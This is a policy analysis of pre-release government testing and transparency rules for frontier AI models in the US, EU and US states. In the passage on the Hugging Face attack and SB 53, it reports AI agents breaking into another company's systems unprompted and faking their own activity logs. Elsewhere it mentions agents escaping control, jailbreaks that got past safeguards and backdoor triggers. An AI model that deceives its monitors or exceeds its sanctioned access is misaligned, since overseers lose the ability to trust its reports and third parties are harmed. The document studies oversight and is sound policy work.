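OpenAI has proposed earlier access to models. On 2 June 2026 it published a blueprint for federal legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and would recommend changes, but it would not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

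The European regulator may never use its right to evaluate a model, and that right probably starts at release. Under OpenAI's proposal, every model above the threshold would automatically be evaluated before release. The proposal is legally weaker in other respects, since it includes nothing like the Commission's power to withdraw a model. It would also leave the release decision with the developer. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that arrangement, which fits poorly with the blueprint's statement that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

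*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is a line-by-line commentary published on 18 June by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It argues that an evaluator that can't withhold permission is in practice a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weak points) with a duty to publish. A developer that ignored CAISI's advice would face bad publicity at first and perhaps liability later. Khan thinks this would work for most purposes, but it fails in the worst cases, because a lawsuit after a biological attack doesn't undo the attack.

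Her other main objection is to the deadline, because the evaluation would constrain companies least when CAISI was busiest. The draft Great American AI Act implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects it to be short of expert staff, for whom the companies can outbid it, more than of computing power. She suggests that a missed deadline should trigger a fixed-length extension instead of automatically allowing the release.

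OpenAI's plan has the same default as Gottheimer's bill, but a missed deadline does less harm because the government has no veto to lose. The public would lose the finding that the developer had to publish, but CAISI could largely make up for this by continuing to test after the launch and publishing its results late.

Khan also notes that there is no accepted way to measure two of the dangers on OpenAI's list, loss of human control and AI that speeds up its own development. That weakens the case for any evaluation, but it weakens the case for a veto more, since under OpenAI's plan a developer could publish its reply to a crude test and carry on. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic instead proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed.

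OpenAI wants Congress to adopt nationally the requirements shared by three state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Congress would build on these requirements, including by giving CAISI a formal role in evaluation, and would then bar the states from regulating the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, while CAISI's methods may take years to develop. In the meantime, the country would have given up working rules for an evaluation that could not yet happen. The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers, so it does not depend on CAISI's testing.

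### Whether a right to look deters

People who favour access without a veto can argue that the regulator doesn't need to inspect often. A developer that knows an inspector could rerun its tests has a reason to report the results honestly, and perhaps to fix any problems they reveal.

How strongly a fine deters a company from hiding a bad result depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be caught and fined. If the company with a turnover of €20 billion could gain €100 million by hiding a bad result and avoiding a delay, the maximum fine of €600 million would be enough to deter it only if it put that chance above one in six. Fear of scandal would lower that threshold, and a smaller fine would raise it. A regulator that has never tested a model will have trouble persuading anyone that the chance is that high.

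Early European enforcement offers limited evidence that a legal duty doesn't achieve much without a penalty. Developers had a duty to publish summaries of their training data from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for the first year. By the end of that year, if Mondaq is right, more than 30 companies had neither published a summary nor come forward to talk. Some may have had an excuse, because models already on the market have a longer transition period. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, calls the AI Office's approach before August very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be prepared. If most of the 30 now publish, the threat of a fine will have worked, though only for paperwork that is easy to check.

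Dangerous behaviour is harder to check, and the companies may not have seen it themselves, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. A fine can't make a company report what it has missed, although it may persuade the company to watch its models more closely.

The objection that access comes too late is strongest for models with public weights, because nobody can recall them. The Act does not exempt the ones that pose systemic risk, but the right to test them would begin at about the time a test could no longer prevent anything. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, a finding like AISI's on Astra's unsanctioned attacks is still useful weeks after launch, because the developer can tighten its monitors or switch a feature off.

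Much of the delay comes from how the Commission works, which it could change. It was still reading the answers to its August questions more than ten weeks later. Under Article 92, the Commission could have opened a systemic-risk evaluation of a new model on launch day if it had had the staff and test environments.

The rest of the lateness comes from the Act's definition of a model, which only the legislature can change. If European law gave the AI Office access some weeks before launch, as OpenAI proposes for CAISI, the office could use its emergency power based on its own testers' findings. It would still have to show an urgent risk and a likely breach of the law. If the testers were only puzzled by a model, or had not finished examining it, the model would still launch on schedule.

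## The case for access by voluntary agreement

The European AI Office probably has no right to test a model before launch. American officials have tested models before launch since 2024 without any such right, because developers agreed to give them access. Supporters see this as the main advantage of voluntary agreements, since a willing company can share a model early, whatever the law says about when a model counts as released.

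Agreements are also quick to make. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs with the US government in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and officials published the first test results that November. No bill to require a review has come close to passing since. The two sides can also rewrite an agreement when the technology changes, as they did in 2026, whereas a law with a fixed computing threshold stays the same until Congress amends it.

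A willing developer may also be more useful to testers than one that complies under threat. Its engineers know how to set the model up, which tools it works best with and where it behaved oddly in training. A hostile company could answer every formal question without volunteering this information. In return, the developer can draw on the government's expertise. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said the company supported government testing partly because much of the expertise on national security threats is inside government, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

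The objection to licensing is partly about China. Trump told reporters he put off signing his June order because he didn't want to "get in the way" of American leadership in AI or risk giving China an edge, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Under a licensing system, every covered launch has to wait for an official's approval, including the many that would have done no harm. The wait would probably hurt small companies most, since they have less money to live on.

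### What the companies agreed to

CAISI began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. It ran its first published evaluation jointly with its British counterpart, testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cybersecurity and software development. The model completed 90 per cent of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36 per cent of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on biological research questions, though it beat them in some cases when given bioinformatics tools. Testers also got around its safeguards and obtained answers that the safeguards should have blocked.

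Those scores are now only of historical interest, but the test showed that a developer would let two governments examine a model and publish an unwelcome result. Some testing also led to repairs. CAISI found, for example, that users could get past Anthropic's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already done a review, and Anthropic fixed the weakness, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The fix did not require a compulsory test, though one could have found the same flaw.

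On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two earlier ones. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from its parent agency NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models. That total appears to cover evaluations both before and after release, so it doesn't show how often CAISI finished in time to influence a launch.

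Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST doesn't mention access to a model's internals, so CAISI probably gets only black-box access.

The companies' motives were mixed. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* describes the agreements as partly a way for companies to show cooperation before a law compels it. If so, the willingness that supporters praise depends on the threat of the mandatory system they oppose, and companies could become less willing if that threat fades.

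Britain also relies on consent. UK AISI worked with Anthropic before the release of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it has since tested Mythos Preview and Astra. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Agreements suit Britain because most of the developers are American, which gives it less power over them than the United States has. Its government would struggle to enforce a law requiring developers to submit models before their American launch, but a cooperative company can share a model with UK AISI as easily as with CAISI.

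### The June executive order

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a second route to early access, with different agencies in charge. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to design a framework. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, had only a consulting role. An earlier draft left Commerce out of the consultation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

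The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on a classified test of its cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would therefore fall outside the framework, although CAISI could still test it if the developer had an agreement.

A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count. If it would, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who get it before the general public. The developer may also choose those partners together with officials.

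Giving partners early access is meant to help defenders. The order directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If a bank repairs its systems before a model becomes generally available, early access has done some good even though nobody delayed the release.

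The 30-day limit was a compromise. BGR reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Trump pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave the government three days of access would still comply with the order.

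The order attaches no consequence to a bad result. Officials could tell the developer what they had found and ask for changes, and the developer would decide whether to make them. The section on early access also states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or pre-clearance for new models. But that clause doesn't limit the government's other legal powers, and the government used one of them ten days later.

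### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In early June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected companies. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch the models off for every customer. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

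The government acted after a trusted partner reported a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified the partner as Amazon. Officials also worried that Mythos had reached partners with close links to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On these accounts, the suspension followed a company's warning after the launch rather than a government test before it.

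Government review did play a part in the models' return. After two weeks of daily talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 with more than 100 American institutions. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The government had in effect licensed two new models under its export powers, within a month of an order that disclaimed any such licensing.

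Supporters of the voluntary approach can defend this. The government acted on a specific worry, and the affair lasted less than three weeks, shorter than the first review period in Gottheimer's bill. A Commerce Department spokesman made a similar point about speed to Semafor.

But Anthropic reasonably objected to the standard. It said that the jailbreak was narrow, that testers could find the same vulnerabilities with other models, and that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases. The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had also found jailbreaks, and a strict rule against them would probably have stopped that model. The export power was also a crude tool, because the ban covered only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, including any who knew the jailbreak.

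OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 for government officials for about a month when they asked it to start with a small group of customers. On 26 June it released the model to about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each one. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected restrictions this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The public release followed on 9 July, so the request delayed it by 13 days at most.

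According to Gold, officials asked for the limits because of the model's advanced capabilities, which is different from finding that its safeguards had failed. The Decoder, citing The Information, traces the push for a phased release to two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. Lutnick then called Altman, even though OpenAI had already told senior officials its plans. A company negotiating this way can't be sure which office's agreement is enough.

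OpenAI accepted the limits but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so it was not simply reacting to that action. But the government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models when OpenAI agreed to the limits, which makes it hard to know how freely OpenAI consented.

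### The unpublished framework

Both disputes took place while officials were still writing the framework meant to govern such cases. On 3 August the White House announced it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Under the June order, the framework must cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners.

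The White House has kept the text private, although the order doesn't classify it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order classifies the cyber test, and officials share the threshold for a covered model with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

Officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August. The companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Both reports may be right if the companies agreed informally, but in that case outsiders can't check whether a company has kept its word. The framework was still private on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models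 remains hidden*.

The government has reasons to keep the test itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a published test could show attackers which abilities worry the government most. But these reasons don't justify hiding how long a review takes, who conducts it or what happens if a model does badly. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the White House's decision not to release its evaluation framework publicly "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

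Smaller AI companies are unhappy too, according to Fortune. Much of the industry doesn't know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. A voluntary system should spare small companies the cost of a licence, but a company that can't read the rules may find it harder to plan a launch than it would under a published law.

### When a developer declines

Developers have shared a good deal without being legally required to. They have given CAISI unreleased models and versions without safeguards, and OpenAI gave officials a month's preview of GPT-5.6. The European Commission has much stronger formal powers but has apparently not yet tested a model.

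But this record comes from companies that chose to take part. Meta attended the August meeting but was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. As The Next Web points out, a company that found a dangerous ability in its own model could legally release it without submitting it for testing. A company with an agreement can also withdraw at any time. CAISI can't demand documents or ask a court to block a launch. It can test some models without the developer's consent, as it did with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, but only after release.

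A developer can also restrict access without openly refusing it. It could give testers only a few days, or an early version that differs from the one it sells. It could also decide that a launch doesn't count as a release, much as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. If the agreement is private, the public might never learn about any of this.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the June order as "voluntary in form", but in practice refusing the government can have serious consequences. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", according to CBS News. That dispute was about military use, not testing, but it gave other developers a reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

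Political pressure makes the voluntary system stronger than the agreements alone would make it, but also less predictable. A developer the administration likes might refuse without consequences, while one it dislikes might be unable to offer a model for weeks even after cooperating. Developers also have less protection against informal pressure than against formal measures. A federal judge blocked the Pentagon's measures after Anthropic sued, but a company that limits its launch after a phone call has no formal decision to challenge in court.

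CAISI depends on the same politics. The White House pushed out one director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). AP reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had recently begun to report informally to a White House office. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A statute couldn't guarantee good leadership, but it could set the centre's duties and require it to publish.

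After the summer's reports of AI agents escaping their developers' control, Trump extended the voluntary approach. On 29 September he and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (AP) article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. In October CAISI, the NSA and CISA added ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and testing, including notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

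These measures leave more of the checking to the companies, some of which have also promised to host embedded evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked AP what role government testing would then play. One answer is that government testers don't depend on the developer for fees, but that independence helps only if the developer gives them access.

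Supporters of agreements can reply that refusing would invite legislation. That threat was weak in 2026, because the administration preferred light regulation. The government could also impose export controls, as it did with Fable 5, but they would come too late for a model whose weights the developer had already published.

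## The case for relying on published documents and checks after release

Mandatory reviews, access rights and voluntary agreements all let officials examine the model itself. A fourth group would rather developers publish what they know, release models when they choose, and answer for any harm or dishonesty that comes to light. They argue that tests before release can't predict much, and they distrust what large companies and governments would do with an approval system.

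How much harm a model does depends heavily on who uses it and for what. A tester can't know whether a model that finds security flaws in software will be more useful to hospitals or to thieves, or what defences an attacker will meet. Customers will also connect a model to tools and find uses that testers with 30 days would not think of. On this view, the law should apply once someone misuses the model, because there is then an offender to punish and a victim to compensate.

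Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) separates bills that police what individuals do with AI from bills that regulate the models. The libertarian magazine dislikes both kinds. Its worry about Hawley and Blumenthal's plan for testing at the Energy Department is that "fewer people will want to advance the technological frontier" if the government can take over a company whose product is too good. A takeover goes further than the bill's testing programme, though the prospect might still scare investors.

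The argument from use is strong for harms that a person chooses to cause and a court can put right. It is much weaker for a method of making a pathogen, because a single misuse may do harm that no court can put right. It also assumes that a person misuses the model, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July.

### Large firms and free speech

Large companies can more easily afford to seek approval than small ones. The trade group ACT | The App Association commissioned a survey estimating that European and British start-ups each lose between €94,000 and €322,000 a year because rules they must meet in advance delay their AI launches. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, reports the figures and warns that they are industry estimates. They are also of little use for judging a review of frontier models, since a threshold like the one Americans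 for Responsible Innovation proposed would exempt start-ups.

The argument is stronger for models with public weights. In July 2026 more than 30 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, argued in an open letter that restrictions on such models would concentrate AI in a few companies that keep theirs closed. A cautious reviewer would probably refuse public weights more often than a chatbot that its developer can switch off, so a review could have this effect even if it treated every applicant fairly. Many small firms build on the models that these larger companies publish.

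Approval can favour insiders even without formal rules. In spring 2026 the White House refused to let Anthropic offer Mythos to more companies, and Anthropic complied. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, argued that informal decisions like this can be worse than formal regulation because they reward people with connections. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed about the danger, but he thinks a formal review that covers only the strongest models and is hard to abuse may be necessary. He blames the improvised decisions on the government's failure to prepare such a review.

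Officials with the power to hold back a model can use it to block one whose answers they dislike, as China's regulator does openly. In *The online 'safety' trap*, published in The Eternally Radical Idea, the free-speech advocate Greg Lukianoff describes AI models as expressive tools, because developers' choices about training and guardrails shape what people can write and learn with them. He sees the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the government claiming a "kill switch" over models that contradict its views or come from developers who oppose it. He allows that officials may have had good reasons, but the public can't judge them because the directive is secret.

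Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and so endangers protected speech. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that Protect Democracy, another non-profit, is suing to obtain the White House's unpublished framework.

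Most of this evidence concerns informal pressure, export controls and military contracts. The government has those tools whether or not Congress creates a review, and a statute could at least require the government to explain its decisions and allow companies to appeal them. The critics can answer that a review would give a hostile administration one more tool. A company with a launch planned for next month may also accept an improper condition because a lawsuit would take longer than the review.

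### How the state laws work

California has the nearest thing to a working alternative. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025.

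Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning for this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench mistakes, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Developers have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence, which legislators can later use to write better rules.

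SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and address catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and protect unreleased model weights. They must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material changes, with a justification, within 30 days.

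Each new model needs a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the day of its release. The report must summarize the risk assessments and their results. Every three months or so, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the public gets an anonymized summary once a year, starting in 2027.

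New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it requires the same frameworks and transparency reports but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power could matter a good deal, because California's definitions change only if the legislature changes them.

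### Whether the law caught the Hugging Face attack

Wiener promised in a press release on the California Senate website that companies would have to report "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control". The attack on Hugging Face involved both. But on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Pho (2026) reported his testimony in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

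The statute lists four types of critical safety incident. Unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the statute defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition covers unsupervised cyberattacks that could cause this much harm, but nothing reported about the July attack suggests damage on that scale.

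The remaining type is harder to rule out. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The act makes an exception for behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than the summaries in Mission Local and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), which both leave out whatever happens during an evaluation. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Mission Local's account of an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which OpenAI hadn't designed the test to elicit.

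So the attack arguably met the definition, unless it failed to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the act doesn't explain. Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August, and his office may not have known about the logs. The office's later statement to Mission Local said only that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible for ordinary break-ins, but this wasn't one. The unclear definition is a particular problem because the developer is the first to decide whether it has anything to report.

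The legislature narrowed the definition to meet opponents' concerns, so that some types of incident now count only if they cause actual harm (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The same round of changes removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's law has much the same gap. It counts loss of control only when someone dies or is injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, and its 72-hour reporting period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred.

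Legislators could close the gap by requiring developers to report any unauthorized break-in by a model, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI has asked California for a weaker rule. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The part of its statement that Engadget quotes doesn't mention reporting the results to the state.

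Supporters of this approach can fairly point out that a review before release might also have missed the attack. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that one of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. No release review would have covered it. Another was GPT-5.6 Sol, and officials had a preview of GPT-5.6 for about a month before its launch.

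The checks after the event were limited, though. Goyal and colleagues note that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. OpenAI invited them, which SB 53 would not have required. California's attorney general has since announced his own investigation.

### What a regulator can check without access

Regulators may not need to inspect a model if the penalties for lying about it are high enough. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum rises to $3 million after a first violation, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive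 consumers, and Londono notes that the agency is already investigating OpenAI.

For a company with revenue of $500 million, $1 million is less than a day's sales. The European maximum for a company of that size is at least 15 times as high. Bad publicity and private lawsuits may worry companies more. The bigger weakness is that the ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception is fair to a company that misconfigures a test, as OpenAI did with Astra's health scores, but it also lets a company that has missed a danger legally publish a reassuring report. Legal risk may also encourage companies to write less, and more vaguely.

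A regulator can use the published documents alone to check that a framework exists, that it covers the required topics and that the transparency report came out on time. These checks have some value. Under SB 53, a large developer in Google's position with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to publish its report by release day unless it could show that it had shared the model mainly for development or evaluation. That would be hard to argue for a model open to the public.

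A regulator can also compare a developer's documents with each other. If a developer promises in its framework to have every major model tested by outsiders, and a system card mentions no such testing, the attorney general has a case. But the documents can't show whether the developer left a worse result out of the card.

The law also does not require the precautions to be effective. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), points out that a company could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about these risks, or drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version. The group quotes Newsom, who said the bill he signed "does a little, not enough", and the California report, which held that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary. The legislature adopted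 the report's disclosure rules but took out the audits.

That leaves employees as one of the main ways the state can learn that a published claim is false. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* objects that SB 53 protects only staff in critical safety roles who report a narrow range of problems. But the act leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees who report violations. An engineer outside the safety team who reported that a published test result was false would therefore probably have some protection, though contractors might not.

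In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state programme to test AI models at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the programme can study only what companies make public. Its scientists can presumably test a released chatbot as any customer could, and rerun published experiments if the developer describes them well enough. They can't test an unreleased model or switch off a closed model's classifiers. They can examine models with public weights most thoroughly, but nobody can recall those models after release.

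Computing power can make up for some of an auditor's lack of access to a model's internals. Goyal and colleagues trained small classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, and tested how well an outside auditor could examine them. For estimating whether a classifier favoured one group of people over another, extra queries and computing helped more than seeing inside it. But access to the internals was decisive when the auditor had to detect a developer passing off the answer to one input as the answer to another. That kind of cheating is closer to what a regulator would fear from a developer with a bad result to hide.

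Legislators could give regulators much better evidence without giving them access to models. The EU's AI Office can demand the test reports behind a published claim. Illinois requires outside audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California's SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't give any official a routine right to read them.

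## What access reveals that documents and developers' own tests do not

A regulator that reads only documents may learn that a developer ran a test a thousand times and saw nothing dangerous. That result is less reassuring the rarer the danger is. Suppose a model does something harmful with probability p each time someone uses it. If the uses are independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 10,000, a thousand tests have only about a 9.5 per cent chance of finding the behaviour.

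If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each test, the chance of missing it in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. For small p, a tester needs about 3/p tests to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, so a one-in-10,000 behaviour requires about 30,000 tests. After n clean tests, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, so a model that passes 1,000 tests could still fail nearly three times per thousand uses. If a popular chatbot handled ten million requests of the relevant kind in a day, even a one-in-10,000 failure would happen about a thousand times.

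Asking a model a short question 30,000 times is cheap, but repeating a long task that often is expensive. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's flagship, typically needed 15 hours and $168 to complete the test once. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, half of CAISI's yearly budget. AISI ran the model 12 times. That is enough to show what the model usually does, but a model that misbehaves in one run out of twenty would complete 12 runs without misbehaving more often than not.

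The same arithmetic applies to developers, who can usually run more tests than an outsider can. So the case for access has to be that outsiders can test differently, not that they can test more. A tester who picks new tasks may find a situation in which an otherwise rare behaviour is common. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can tell how likely a particular reply is without waiting for it to appear, although this only works well for replies short enough to write down in advance. If a model has a backdoor whose trigger no tester thinks to type, the chance of finding it this way is zero, however many queries they run.

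### How much each kind of access is worth

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to do more than query a model. The paper is now a standard reference for that position. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite it to support their claim that evaluators with limited access and technical information often can't fully assess the properties a developer reports. Legislators still need to know how much each further level of access improves an audit, and whether auditors could get the same result with more queries.

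Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in November 2026 by simulating an auditor. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to carry out an audit using only what an auditor could obtain, and they varied the auditor's access, data and computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probes received only the model's output. The next level provided the numerical scores or probabilities behind that output, and later levels added the activations of one hidden layer after another (the stages of computation between input and output), usually starting nearest the output. The researchers varied data by changing the number of queries the auditor could make, and computing power by changing the size of the probe.

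The researchers scored every combination of resources 64 times with different random settings. Lines joining the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map, show where an auditor could trade one resource for another. Each score is a minimum for what an auditor could do with those resources, since somebody might design a better probe.

The auditor had to estimate a classifier's fairness gap (the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people), detect when a developer had swapped in the answer to a different input, and tell whether a language model's reply was a lie.

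For the last two, the score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Audit task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe is fairly large | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
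| Spotting a swapped answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises the average score from 0.50 to about 0.7 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps, except for the very smallest probes |
| Spotting a lie | Four language models with public weights | Adds 0.13 with the first hidden layer, then 0.01 or less with each further one | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds 0.035 at most |

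The fairness result makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor mostly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

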